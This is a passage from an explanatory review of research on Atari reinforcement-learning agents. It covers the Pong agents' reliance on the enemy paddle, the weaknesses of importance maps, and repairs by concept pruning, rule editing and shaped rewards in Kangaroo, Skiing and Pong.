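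For the HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO pixel agents for 10 million frames with three random seeds. The agents averaged 16.0 on ordinary Pong and −12.6 on LazyEnemy. Agents trained on LazyEnemy from the start reached 18.1 there, so the altered game is not too hard for this kind of network. Those agents could not have used the enemy's paddle to locate an approaching ball, since the paddle no longer follows it.

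Blüml and colleagues repeated the comparison with agents that had trained for 200 million frames. In the table, M-DQN, i-DQN and C51 are later variants of DQN. IMPALA, like PPO, adjusts a policy directly, but it collects experience on a larger scale and uses a more complex network. Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of the game. The last column gives each agent's lead over random play in LazyEnemy as a share of its lead in ordinary Pong.

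| Player | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy | Lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 14% |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | 11% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 7% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | 30% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 15% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 90% |
| Human participants | −15.2 | −12.2 | 155% |

Five of the six algorithms lost most of their lead, which supports the view that the agents rely on the enemy's movement. Missing or unfamiliar objects cannot explain these drops, because LazyEnemy removes no objects and adds no unfamiliar ones. The altered game also does not seem harder, since freezing the enemy does not affect the approaching ball and leaves the enemy in a worse starting position for the agent's next shot.

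The human scores are weaker evidence that LazyEnemy is no harder than ordinary Pong. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, at −18 to −10 on ordinary Pong and −17 to −6 on LazyEnemy. Everyone also played LazyEnemy last, after at least 25 minutes of practice on the original, so some of the improvement may come from experience. The participants lost badly in both versions. The PPO agent, after losing its cue, played about as well as these beginners did on ordinary Pong.

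A score of −15 corresponds to losing by about 21 to 6, so these agents still won some points, whereas the agents on NoEnemy did no better than random play. Following the enemy paddle could explain this difference. In LazyEnemy, the enemy's paddle stays at the height where it hit the ball, and a nearly flat shot arrives at almost the same height. An agent that follows the motionless paddle would therefore catch some flat shots and miss most steep ones. Unfamiliar inputs may also have contributed to the complete collapse on NoEnemy.

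### How much the agents rely on the enemy

A large drop on LazyEnemy does not mean that an agent ignores the ball. Suppose that it aims its paddle at a weighted average of the two heights:

target = w × enemy's height + (1 − w) × ball's height

In ordinary Pong, the enemy paddle and the ball are at nearly the same height, so the agent plays about equally well whatever weight w, between 0 and 1, it gives the enemy's height. In LazyEnemy, its target is off by w times the vertical gap between the enemy and the ball. The ball in the made-up frame rises about 93 pixels as it crosses the screen, so the gap is about 93 pixels when the ball reaches the agent. The paddle extends 8 pixels from its middle, so the agent misses this ball if w is greater than 8/93, or about 0.09, and would therefore miss even with 90% of the weight on the ball.

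A real policy is more complicated than this formula, but the same reasoning applies. The scores show that most of these agents rely on the enemy enough to lose, but even a small reliance may be enough for that. The stronger claim that an agent largely ignores the ball is based on a SCoBot's decision tree.

By the same reasoning, IMPALA's result suggests that it relies very little on the enemy. Its drop from 9 to 6 is also within the uncertainty of the measurements. Blüml and colleagues think the likely reasons are its distributed data collection, its smoother policy updates and its correction for experience from slightly outdated versions of the policy. IMPALA differs from the other agents in several ways, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters.

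Two sets of PPO agents that received images with the background masked out, leaving the objects, also kept most of their lead. They scored 18 and 19 on ordinary Pong and about 12 on LazyEnemy, even though the images included the enemy's paddle and they could have learned to follow it. This is possibly because the ball is easier to pick out without the background. That would fit the suggestion that agents turn to the paddle when the ball is a less reliable cue, but the experiment did not test this explanation. The correlation between the ball and the enemy allows agents to learn the shortcut, but they do not always learn it.

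### Why importance maps did not reveal the shortcut

Researchers had studied Pong agents for years before this discovery, often using importance maps like the attribution maps in the CoinRun study. Delfosse and colleagues made such maps for their PPO agents and for several DQN agents. The maps highlighted all three moving objects: the agent's paddle, the ball and the enemy's paddle. This agreed with maps Weitkamp and colleagues had published in 2018.

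These maps fit an agent that follows the enemy as well as they fit one that plays properly, so an observer could easily take them as a sign of proper play. An agent that plays properly would locate its own paddle, track the ball and look for a way past the enemy. An agent that follows the enemy would also need the heights of both paddles, and it might use the ball for something else, such as predicting when it will arrive.

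The maps are ambiguous because they measure how strongly each part of the screen influences the output, but not what the network does with the information. In the weighted average above, both objects influence the target at any value of w between 0 and 1, so a map would highlight both the ball and the enemy at w = 0.9 and at w = 0.1. The highlights might differ in brightness because of w, but they could also differ because the ball is much smaller than a paddle. The enemy's appearance on the map also does not look suspicious, since its position can legitimately affect how the agent aims.

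Atrey, Clary and Jensen had raised this concern more generally in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020). They reviewed how researchers used saliency maps to explain reinforcement learning agents, and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They proposed treating each explanation as a hypothesis, then changing the game to see whether the agent behaves as predicted. They considered the maps useful for exploration, but not explanations by themselves.

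NoEnemy and LazyEnemy are tests of this kind. An agent that places its paddle by tracking the ball should still return the ball when the enemy is frozen, but most of the pixel agents did not. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that their results cast serious doubt on how faithful and detailed such maps are. The lack of detail is the clearer problem, because the maps may have correctly shown that all three objects influenced the network, in which case observers misinterpreted them.

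A path through a decision tree is more specific than an importance map because it shows which relation the agent used. A condition such as "the vertical distance between the paddles is below this value" is much harder to interpret as a sign of intended play than a highlighted paddle is. In this case, the researchers could see from the path which object to hide or freeze. They could have run the same tests without a tree if they had already suspected the enemy's paddle, but the importance maps gave them no particular reason to suspect it.

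### From the tree to the networks

The tree is only indirect evidence about the network it imitates, because VIPER fits it to the network's actions in ordinary Pong, where the ball and the enemy are nearly always at the same height. If the network moved its paddle toward the ball and the tree moved it toward the enemy, their actions would differ only when the agent's paddle was between the heights of the ball and the enemy. With an average gap of about 3 pixels between those heights, this would happen in only about 2% of states if the agent's paddle were equally likely to be anywhere in its range. The share would be higher in real play, because a skilled agent keeps its paddle close to the ball.

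A tree that tests the enemy's distance is still some evidence that the network also uses the enemy. The fitting procedure selects the tests that best reproduce the network's actions, so a network that follows the ball should usually produce a tree that tests the ball's distance. But the difference in fit can be small, and the choice may depend on which states are in the sample. Running the network itself on LazyEnemy, before distillation, would test whether it uses the enemy.

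Pixel agents have no tree to read, so the conclusion that they follow the enemy rests entirely on their behavior. Scores measure that behavior indirectly, since an agent can lose points by following a motionless enemy or by moving erratically. A more informative test would record the height of the agent's paddle in LazyEnemy each time the ball arrives. The paddle should be near the enemy's height if the agent follows the enemy, but could be anywhere if the unusual combination of positions has merely confused it.

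The same measurement would help to decide whether this is goal misgeneralization in the stricter sense that Shah and colleagues use. Delfosse and colleagues call the fault a misaligned goal and compare it with the CoinRun agent's. A Pong agent that smoothly matched the height of a motionless enemy while the ball went past would be a similar case, with "stay level with the enemy" as its proxy goal. An agent that cannot find the ball without the enemy would show a failure of capability. The random-level scores on NoEnemy are consistent with either explanation.

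## Whether removing or correcting a concept repairs the agent

A person who finds that a policy relies on the wrong concept can respond in several ways that are easy to confuse:

- Pruning removes the concept from the inputs, and a new policy then learns without it.
- Masking keeps the trained policy but replaces the concept's value with a constant.
- Run-time correction also keeps the trained policy. It replaces a concept value that the agent predicted wrongly with the true one, as when a radiologist corrects the bone-spur value behind a grade.
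- Rule editing changes a condition in the policy itself, so it requires a policy that a person can read, such as a decision tree.

The made-up policy aims its paddle at a weighted average of the enemy's height and the ball's height, here with equal weights. In the example shot on LazyEnemy, the ball reaches the agent at a height of about 49 while the enemy's paddle is still at 142. The mask sets the enemy's height to 112, the middle of the paddle's range, and the edit replaces the enemy's height with the ball's. The table shows where the policy aims after each operation.

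| Operation | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Misses by 47 pixels |
| Run-time correction | 96 | Misses by 47 pixels |
| Masking | 81 | Misses by 32 pixels |
| Rule editing | 49 | Returns the ball |
| Pruning and retraining | 49, if the new policy learns to follow the ball | Returns the ball |

Run-time correction changes nothing because 142 is already the enemy's true height. The error is in how the policy uses that number. Masking removes the misleading number, but the policy still gives half its weight to whatever value replaces it. The masked policy would therefore miss the same shot in ordinary Pong, where the original policy would have returned it.

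In NoEnemy, the closest thing to a masking experiment in Pong, trained agents' scores fell to the level of random play. Masking can reveal that a policy depends on a concept, but it doesn't let the policy learn what to do instead.

### Telling an image classifier what to ignore

The idea of repairing a model through its concepts comes from image classification. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) built a classifier from two networks. The first turns a picture of simple solids into a table of each object's size, shape, color, material and position. The second classifies the picture using only that table.

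The training pictures contain deliberate shortcuts. One class always contains a large cube and a large cylinder, and in training the large cube is always gray. Another class contains a small sphere that is always metal in training. A third class has no shortcut. The classifier was right on 98.6% of pictures with the shortcuts and 81.7% of test pictures without them.

To repair the model, the researchers calculate how much each table entry contributed to a decision. A user marks the entries that should not matter, and training then adds a penalty that grows with those entries' contribution. The user can also give one rule for all pictures, such as never using the color gray.

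That rule raised accuracy on the class with the gray cubes from 53.0% to 83.5%, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the three classes count equally, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. The size of this drop is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs. Still, discouraging the use of one misleading concept seems to have worsened decisions that had been mostly correct. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the feedback gave the true rules for every class, but only someone who already knows the solution can provide those rules.

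Stammer and colleagues also gave feedback on the picture, by marking the relevant objects for an ordinary image network. Accuracy rose only from 70.3% to 70.8%, probably because the cube was the right object to look at and only its color was misleading. The importance maps in Pong have a similar limitation.

### What a person can prune from a SCoBot

Pruning is stricter than a penalty, which only discourages the use of a concept. Delfosse and colleagues add a step to the SCoBot chain in which a person keeps only part of the object list:

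s —ω→ Ω → Ω̄ —μ→ Γ̄ —ρ→ a

The bar marks a reduced set. There are four ways to reduce what the policy can use:

- Keep a subset Ω̄ of the objects and properties. In Pong, a person can drop the score display or the color values.
- Keep a subset F̄ of the relation functions, for example by dropping the function that names an object's color.
- Restrict which objects a function may take. A person can keep vertical distance in general but forbid it for the two paddles.
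- Keep a subset Ā of the actions, leaving out those that duplicate another action or do nothing.

The first three determine the shorter vector of relations Γ̄, and the action selector trains on that vector from the start. (The paper's text counts LEFT and RIGHT among the Pong actions that do nothing, but its list of settings keeps them. The list is presumably right, since the emulator uses those names for moving the paddle down and up.)

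Forbidding one relation does not necessarily remove the information it carries. In the made-up Pong frame, the vertical distance from the player to the enemy is −22. A neural network can easily recover this value by adding the distance from the player to the ball (−24) and the distance from the ball to the enemy (2). Delfosse and colleagues suggest at one point that removing the enemy from the distance relation forces the agent to rely on relevant features. That holds only if every distance involving the enemy is removed and the enemy's coordinates do not reach the action selector some other way.

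The repair removed the enemy from the object list, which also deleted everything calculated from it. It also pruned colors, orientation, speed, straight-line distance and several other relations. This left mainly the current and previous positions of the ball and the agent's paddle, with their directed distances and velocities.

### The repaired Pong agent

The pruned agent scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the unpruned one. Scores varied by almost 2 points between runs, so this is effectively a tie. The pruned agent took 5 hours 42 minutes to train, instead of 7 hours 41 minutes. It could also play NoEnemy.

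The agent wins without seeing its opponent by returning steep shots, most of which the opponent misses wherever it is. An agent needs about 1.3 of these shots on average to win a point. Knowing the opponent's position could reduce that number slightly, but an agent that reliably returns the ball can try again if the opponent returns a steep shot.

Work by another group supports the conclusion that the enemy's position is unnecessary. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) is a method for training concept-bottleneck agents with few human labels. Its seven concepts for Pong are based on the inputs of the VIPER tree and likewise leave out the enemy. A PPO agent trained with the true values of these concepts scored 21, the maximum. The LICORICE agent, which predicted the concepts from images, did about as well with 5,000 labeled examples.

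The pruned agent's success on NoEnemy is weaker evidence than it looks. Two states that differ only in the enemy's paddle produce the same reduced list Ω̄, and therefore the same relations and the same action. Hiding the enemy therefore cannot affect the pruned agent's decisions, whatever it has learned. Since the hidden enemy still plays as usual, the agent's score on NoEnemy should equal its score on ordinary Pong apart from chance. NoEnemy tested what the original agents relied on, but for the pruned agent it mostly confirms that the researchers removed the enemy correctly.

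The main advantage of pruning is that it guarantees the enemy's position will not directly influence the agent's decisions in any situation, whereas an experiment can only sample some of the situations the agent might meet. The enemy can still affect the agent through the way it returns the ball, as it should.

The guarantee covers only the removed concept. If another input also happens to correlate with good actions, training can use that one instead. Some shortcuts may not need any particular concept. In CoinRun, a person might notice that an agent heads for the wall at the end of the level and prune the wall concept. But if the agent has learned to move right, which works just as well in training and does not require seeing a wall, pruning would leave its behavior unchanged. The CoinRun agents did keep going right when they could pass through the wall.

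The pruned agent is also a new agent, trained from scratch. Its score shows that PPO can find a good policy without the enemy's position, but the faulty policy itself is unchanged. For most purposes this does not matter, except that every repair by pruning requires a full training run. In Pong, that takes less than six hours on one computer.

### When pruning removes too much

An agent that cannot see the enemy cannot aim away from it, which would probably be a disadvantage against an opponent that caught most steep shots. One could write a relation that gives the enemy's position only while the ball is moving away from the agent. The agent could then use that position to help with its next shot, but not as a substitute for the position of an approaching ball. Delfosse and colleagues do not report trying this.

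In Boxing, the guided SCoBot's published score was 69.0, compared with 97.1 for the unguided one. A likely reason is that Boxing was the only one of the nine games in which the researchers pruned the objects' previous positions. They also removed speed and velocity. This left the agent with only the boxers' current positions and the distances between them, so nothing in its input shows whether the opponent is approaching or retreating.

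Distillation may also have contributed to the 28-point difference. Delfosse and colleagues appear to compare guided decision trees with unguided neural networks. If so, the difference includes any points the agent lost when VIPER turned its network into a tree. Testing the guided network before distillation would separate the two effects. The same uncertainty applies to Pong, but the pruned agent kept its score there.

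Pruning seems to have helped in Seaquest, a submarine game with many objects on screen. The guided agents scored more than twice as much as the unguided ones, and training took about 9 hours instead of 25. According to the paper's list of settings, the guided agents kept only the type, position and orientation of each object, and no relations. With fewer inputs, PPO has less irrelevant variation to handle. In three of the other games where pruning was the only guidance (Asterix, Freeway and Tennis), it made little difference. In Bowling the guided agents did better, but the difference could be chance.

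The researchers pruned whatever they considered unimportant for mastering each game. The results in Boxing suggest that this judgment can be wrong even for people who know the games well. (A later section discusses methods that select concepts automatically.)

### Correcting concept values at run time

Correcting a concept at run time helps when the agent has misread its surroundings. Ye and colleagues tested this on their concept-based agents in four environments. They made the predicted concepts unreliable, for example by changing each discrete value at random 20% of the time, which substantially reduced the agents' reward. Then they reset the concepts to their true values, starting with those that individually improved the reward the most, and the reward rose as they corrected more. In a small grid world where the agent has to unlock a door, correcting the value for whether the door was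 open was enough to change the agent's action.

The researchers had added the errors themselves, and the policy worked well when its inputs were accurate. An agent that follows the enemy's paddle in Pong has a flawed policy even when its inputs are accurate. If it misread the enemy's position, correcting the value would help it follow the enemy more accurately.

The correction also has to come from a person or program that knows the true value at that moment. A radiologist has time to check ten clinical signs, but a Pong agent acts about 12 times per second, so only another program could keep up with it. If that program can supply reliable values, the agent might as well use them from the start.

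Even for image classifiers, accurate concepts do not always produce better answers. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test in which researchers strengthened every concept that the labels marked as present in a picture. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1%. The intervention fixed 41% of the wrong answers and changed 2.7% of the right ones. On a collection of bird photographs it fixed 61% of the wrong answers but changed 9.9% of the right ones, so about half of the gain from fixing errors was lost again. (Accuracy there still rose from 76.5% to 83.2%.)

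Correcting a concept can make a classifier worse because its second part learned from predicted concepts, which may contain more information than their names suggest. For example, a predicted value for "wing color" might also carry some information about the background, which is called concept leakage. If the second part uses this extra information, overwriting the value removes it. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a training penalty that limits leakage. With the penalty, accuracy rose steadily as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts.

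Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped less when the second part of the model combined the concepts linearly than when it combined them nonlinearly, although both versions were about equally accurate before correction. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much corrections will help.

Leakage is also a problem for pruning. If the value labeled "ball position" partly reflected the enemy's paddle, removing the enemy from the list would not remove its influence. The repaired Pong agent avoids this because its values come from the game's memory and from fixed formulas, but values from a detector that learns from pixels could contain leakage.

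### Editing the rule

INTERPRETER policies are Python programs, so a person can change them in a text editor. Kohler and colleagues edited the Pong program by replacing `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in the one condition that tests the enemy's height. The edited program played ordinary Pong about as well as before and avoided the drop in score on LazyEnemy. They point out that this required no retraining, unlike the SCoBot repair.

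The replacement works well partly because the two heights are nearly equal in ordinary Pong, so the program's threshold for the height still makes sense after the edit and most decisions stay the same. If no other concept had similar values, the editor would have to find a new threshold or write a new rule.

This program may also have been easier to repair than the SCoBot. It checks the enemy's position only when the ball is toward the enemy's side of the screen, and most of its other conditions concern the ball. Read literally, the enemy condition moves the agent's paddle down when the enemy is high and up when the enemy is low, so the program does not simply keep level with the enemy. In smaller Pong programs from the same method, the most important feature was the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball. The edit fixed a real dependence on the enemy, but there is no comparable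 result for a policy that relies on the enemy throughout.

The same substitution is still easy in a tree with hundreds of tests, since a computer can replace every distance to the enemy with the distance to the ball. It is harder to know whether each replacement is right, because some of those tests may help the agent aim. The edit also changes only the tree, not the network it imitates, so distilling the network again may bring the shortcut back.

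Editing can add behavior that the agent never learned. According to the manual, the goal of Seaquest is to rescue as many divers as possible, but the game gives no reward for bringing each diver back, so agents learn to shoot enemies instead. Kohler and colleagues edited a 32-node program by adding one condition at the start, which sends the submarine up when a diver is present. The edited program saved at least one diver in 98.5% of games, up from 18.6% before the edit. Pruning alone could not be expected to do this, because a new policy would still learn from the same reward. Saving one diver is a much lower standard than the manual's, and the paper does not report how many divers the edited program saved in total or how the edit affected its score.

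People can also combine programs. In Tennis, no single program of up to 64 nodes matched the network. Kohler and colleagues extracted a separate 32-node program for each side of the net and added a test that chooses between them. This combination did better than a single 32-node or 64-node program used for the whole game.

### Whether other people could make these repairs

The researchers already knew much about the faults they repaired. Stammer and colleagues designed the shortcuts in their images and simulated the user's feedback. Delfosse and colleagues did the pruning themselves, after studying how the enemy moves in Pong. Kohler's group, which included Delfosse, edited its Pong program when the shortcut was already known. Ye and colleagues took their corrections from the true concept values instead of asking people for them.

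In the survey of 19 practitioners that compared INTERPRETER with other methods, participants also rated from 0 to 10 how easily they could correct each policy if it behaved badly. INTERPRETER again scored highest. Participants did not have to correct any policy, so the ratings only measure how easy each format looks to edit. A participant could give a high rating without noticing that the Pong program uses the enemy's height.

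None of these works gave outsiders a faulty agent and measured whether they could find and remove the shortcut. Such a study would also need some agents without a shortcut, because people who expect a fault might prune concepts that a good policy needs, as may have happened in Boxing.

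## Faulty rewards in Kangaroo and Skiing, and rewards built from concepts

Since pruning does not help when the reward itself pays for the wrong behavior, Delfosse and colleagues also let a person add rewards computed from concepts. They present these as a remedy for misalignment, a word that covers several different faults in their work and in that of Blüml and colleagues:

| Fault | Does the intended behavior earn the most reward in training? | What goes wrong | Example |
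|---|---|---|---|
| Bad cue for the right goal | Yes | In a changed setting, the agent can no longer do the task | Pong, on one reading |
| Wrong goal | Yes | In a changed setting, the agent skillfully does something else | CoinRun |
| Wrong reward | No | The agent does something else even in training | Kangaroo |

These faults need different repairs. Moving the coin in some training levels fixed the CoinRun agents without changing the reward. Varying the levels of Kangaroo would not help if punching monkeys gave the most reward in all of them.

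### Whether the Pong agents have a wrong goal

Delfosse and colleagues classify Pong as a case of goal misalignment, which they define as optimizing a side-goal that matches the target goal during training but not afterwards. "Stay level with the enemy" fits this definition, and a policy with this side-goal would pursue it very competently in ordinary Pong.

The argument against calling this goal misgeneralization is that the agents stop returning the ball, which is the main skill Pong requires. The strict definition of goal misgeneralization, which Langosco and colleagues also use, excludes such a loss of competence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls it capability misgeneralization. Blüml and colleagues also describe the enemy's paddle as something the agent uses to estimate the ball's height. On that description, the agent has the right goal of meeting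 the ball but a bad way of locating it.

Checking whether the agent still matches the enemy's motionless paddle in LazyEnemy would settle the matter. In their maze study, Brown and Young put each agent in 100 mazes with the same two objects and counted how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. In LazyEnemy, one could similarly count how often the agent's paddle is level with the ball, the enemy or neither when the ball arrives. A paddle usually level with the enemy would indicate a wrong goal in the behavioral sense, and one usually level with neither would indicate lost competence.

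A paddle placed at random would be within 8 pixels of the enemy's about 10% of the time, so the count needs a baseline, as in Armstrong and colleagues' test of the CoinRun agent. A motionless paddle is easy to match, so a stronger test would have the enemy move independently of the ball. The published Pong results give scores rather than paddle positions, so for now "shortcut" seems a safer description than "wrong goal".

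Even this measurement would not distinguish an agent that aims to match the enemy's height from one that mistakes the enemy's height for the ball's, because both would put the paddle in the same place. The difference could still affect which repair works. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with separate models of the world and of the reward. Improving its model of the world makes it more capable, but if its model of the reward is wrong, it also gets better at pursuing the wrong thing. Similarly, a clearer view of the ball could help a Pong agent that is trying to locate it, but not one that only aims to stay level with the enemy.

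### Adding up concepts

The added reward is a weighted sum of the entries in Γ, the vector of relations:

R = Σ α_g · g

Here g is the value of one concept, and α_g is a weight that a person sets to a positive number to encourage the concept or a negative number to discourage it. The agent trains on the sum of R and the game's own reward. In the made-up Pong frame, the straight-line distance from player to ball is 55.5 pixels, so a weight of −0.01 on this distance adds −0.555 to the reward at that step.

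A reward for closeness has to use the absolute value of the distance, because the distance can be negative. In the same frame, the vertical distance from player to ball is −24 because the ball is above the paddle. A weight of −0.01 turns this into a bonus of 0.24, which grows as the ball gets further above the paddle. Several formulas in the SCoBots paper have problems of this kind, described below, which suggests that the formulas only loosely summarize the code the researchers ran.

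### Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who starts on the lowest floor and has to climb to the top, where monkeys hold her joey captive. She earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. According to Delfosse and colleagues, punching monkeys gives a higher return than climbing to the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight.

Whether this reward is faulty depends on which account of the game one follows. The manual that Delfosse and colleagues quote describes only the rescue. Farama Foundation's *Kangaroo* describes the goal as scoring as many points as possible while rescuing the baby, and an agent that spends the whole game punching monkeys does quite well at scoring but neglects the rescue.

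The researchers' added reward encourages progress along the route to the joey. The program uses the kangaroo's height to determine which floor she is on. On the lowest floor, it gives one unit for each pixel she moves right, and on the next floor, one unit for each pixel she moves left, alternating up to the top. It also gives a fifth of a unit for each pixel she climbs. It subtracts the same amounts when she moves the wrong way.

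The paper's main text describes this reward as based on the distance to the joey, but the code never uses the joey's position. Rewarding horizontal closeness would have guided the agent poorly, since the joey is at the top left and the route begins by going right. A person worked out the route and wrote it into the reward, which helps the agent much more than identifying the goal.

With this reward, guided SCoBots averaged 4,050 points, compared with 2,777 for unguided ones and 790 for pixel agents. Delfosse and colleagues report that the guided agents completed the level every time and the other two kinds never did. This is convincing evidence that the guided agents learned the rescue, but it does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the researchers also pruned these agents' inputs and 10 of their 18 actions. The pruned actions included all eight that combine the fire button with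 a direction, and removing them may have made fighting less attractive.

The scores also make it unclear whether the reward is at fault. If punching earned the most points, an agent that went for the joey should score less than one that stayed to fight, but the guided agents scored more. The unguided agents may have found an easy source of points and never discovered that climbing was better, in which case the reward is adequate and the problem is a failure to explore. However, pixel agents under the older v4 settings scored more than three times as much as the guided SCoBots, and the paper does not describe how they earned those points. If they earned them by punching, the reward is at fault.

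### Skiing

Skiing has a different problem: the important part of the reward comes too late. The game deducts between 3 and 7 points at each step for elapsed time, and adds a large reward only at the end, depending on how many pairs of flags the skier went through. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value, so the agent has little reason to steer toward the flags. Even if the agent gets the final reward, it is hard to determine which of its many moves earned it, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

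The researchers first added a reward for being close to both flags of the next pair. The agents learned to stop between the flags and stay there. The printed formula is the sum of the two horizontal distances:

R₁ = D(player, flag 1) + D(player, flag 2)

Suppose the flags are at x = 60 and x = 92. With unsigned distances, a skier anywhere between them gets a reward of 32 and a skier at x = 40 gets 20 + 52 = 72, so the formula rewards missing the gate. With signed distances, it rewards staying as far left as possible. It works as described only if the distances are unsigned and their sum is negated, which gives −32 everywhere between the flags and −72 at x = 40.

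The corrected formula also explains why the agents stopped. A skier standing between the flags receives the best possible value at every step, whereas moving on brings up another pair that is probably off to one side. Reaching the finish would end the time penalties, but it is too far away to influence the agents much.

The researchers then added a second reward, for downhill speed. In the main text, the combined reward uses the change in distance to the flags since the previous step instead of the distance itself. The sign of this change is reversed, because the formula subtracts the old distance from the new one and so rewards the skier for moving away from the flags. The speed term is also puzzling, because the skier stays at the same height on the screen while the slope scrolls past. A vertical velocity calculated from the skier's screen positions would therefore always be zero. The code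 presumably measures speed another way, for example from the movement of the flags.

Guided SCoBots averaged −6,530, a large improvement over the −23,004 of unguided ones. The human reference is −4,336, which puts the guided agents at 83% on the human-normalized scale. Delfosse and colleagues describe this as reaching human scores, which is a little generous for the average, although the spread between runs was 3,326 points.

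### Rewarding closeness to the ball in Pong

The researchers also tried an added reward in Pong, mainly to speed up learning. A random agent loses points all the time but took 2,230 steps on average to win one. With a reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball's height, an agent that was just starting to learn made a winning shot about every 820 steps, or 2.7 times as often. (The formula is again printed as the plain vertical distance, which would pay the agent for avoiding the ball.)

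Delfosse and colleagues add that these agents do not rely on the enemy to master the game. If so, the added reward is an alternative to pruning that lets the agent keep seeing its opponent. But they report no scores for these agents on NoEnemy or LazyEnemy, and the reward alone does not rule out the shortcut. If the ball and the agent's paddle were at independent random heights, they would be 52 pixels apart on average. Copying the enemy's height reduces this distance to about 3 pixels, which earns 94% of the available added reward.

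The reward probably weakens the shortcut, because the agent now loses reward for the remaining 3 pixels at every step, not only when the ball arrives. If the weight is too large, however, the agent will prefer keeping the paddle well centered to winning points, since winning shots come from the outer parts of the paddle.

### Retraining an agent that already has the fault

Delfosse and colleagues trained their guided agents from scratch. Continuing to train a faulty agent with a better reward would often be more convenient, but earlier goals persisted in Brown and Young's maze study, which suggests that the agent might keep its faulty goal.

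Brown and Young explain this persistence with a simple model. Each feature, such as "red" or "cross", has a weight, and an object's value is the sum of its features' weights. Training raises the weights of the goal's features until the value of the goal reaches a certain level, and then stops. For a made-up example, let this level be 4 and let every weight start at 0:

| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
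| After training on red crosses | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After further training on red rings | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The red ring already had a value of 2 when the second stage began, so "ring" gained only 1. It would have gained 2 in an untrained agent. The agent now values a red cross at 5 and a red ring at 4, so it still prefers its old goal to the one it learned last. (The full model also lets some features gain weight faster than others, and lets training on one feature affect another.)

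Something similar might happen in Pong. An agent that already wins by following the enemy gets most of the available reward, so it has little pressure to learn about the ball. This is only an analogy. Brown and Young used a single kind of network, trained each agent with one random seed, and tested them only in mazes. Their model also predicted the agents' choices nearly as well when it ignored the order of training, so the order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. A direct test would train a faulty Pong agent further with the closeness reward and then run it on LazyEnemy.

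### When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

The skier who stopped between the flags illustrates a familiar problem. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a learner that must ride a bicycle to a distant goal and also receives a reward for keeping its balance. If turning toward the goal is risky, the best policy may be to ride in circles and collect the balancing reward forever.

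Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a class of added rewards that cannot cause this. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, they proved that an added reward preserves the optimal policy if it has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the old state, s′ is the new one and Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. The reason is that the added rewards cancel over time. Their discounted sum is

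[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) is left (if the potential is zero when the episode ends). The agent's actions don't affect the starting state s₀, so these terms change every policy's return by the same amount and give the agent nothing extra for moving in a loop.

As *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* puts the contrast, direct shaping pays for how good the current state is, and potential-based shaping pays for improvement. The rewards in the SCoBots paper compare with the condition as follows:

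| Added reward | Pays for | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the ball in Pong | The current state | No |
| Closeness to the flags in Skiing | The current state | No |
| Change in distance to the flags, plus speed | Progress since the last step | Only approximately |
| Route to the joey in Kangaroo | Progress since the last step | Only approximately, and not across lives |

The progress rewards are not exactly potential-based because they leave out the discount factor. A reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals the potential-based reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), which at γ = 0.99 is an extra 1% of the potential at every step. The Kangaroo reward is also zero at the start of an episode and after a crash, which presumably means the loss of a life. A kangaroo that climbs two floors and dies therefore keeps the reward for climbing and can earn it again on her next life. If a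 level has two ways between the same floors, she could also repeatedly go up one and down the other, collecting the horizontal rewards on each lap.

An added reward that fails the condition is not necessarily harmful. Ng and colleagues showed that such a reward may change the optimal policy, and that ruling this out requires knowing more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this part of the proof relies on an assumption about how the environment moves between states. The guided agents in Kangaroo rescued the joey despite the gaps in their reward. The theorem also concerns the optimal policy, which PPO may not find in 20 million frames.

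The theorem also implies that an added reward that meets its condition cannot correct a wrong one. If punching monkeys is the best way to score in Kangaroo, it remains the best way after the reward is added. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a reward has the same effect on certain learning algorithms as changing their initial estimates of how good each action is. It can therefore help an agent reach the same goal sooner, which is what Skiing and Pong need, since their own rewards seem adequate. Changing what an agent ultimately pursues requires giving up the theorem's guarantee and checking what the new reward does.

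### Rewards written by a language model

Writing these rewards takes time and some programming knowledge. In *OCALM*, Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4-turbo write them from a short description of the game and the code that defines its objects. They first asked the model for useful relations, such as whether two objects are touching, then for a reward function that uses them, and finally for a version scaled to between −1 and 1. The model produced a commented Python program that a person can read before training starts.

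The object list serves only to calculate the reward. The agents learned from pixels using PPO, for 10 million frames and with three random seeds. The table gives their average game scores, which the agents did not see during training. In the "direct" version, the model wrote the reward in one go, without the steps for relations and scaling.

| Game | Trained on the game's reward | OCALM reward | Direct version | Random play |
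|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.8 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
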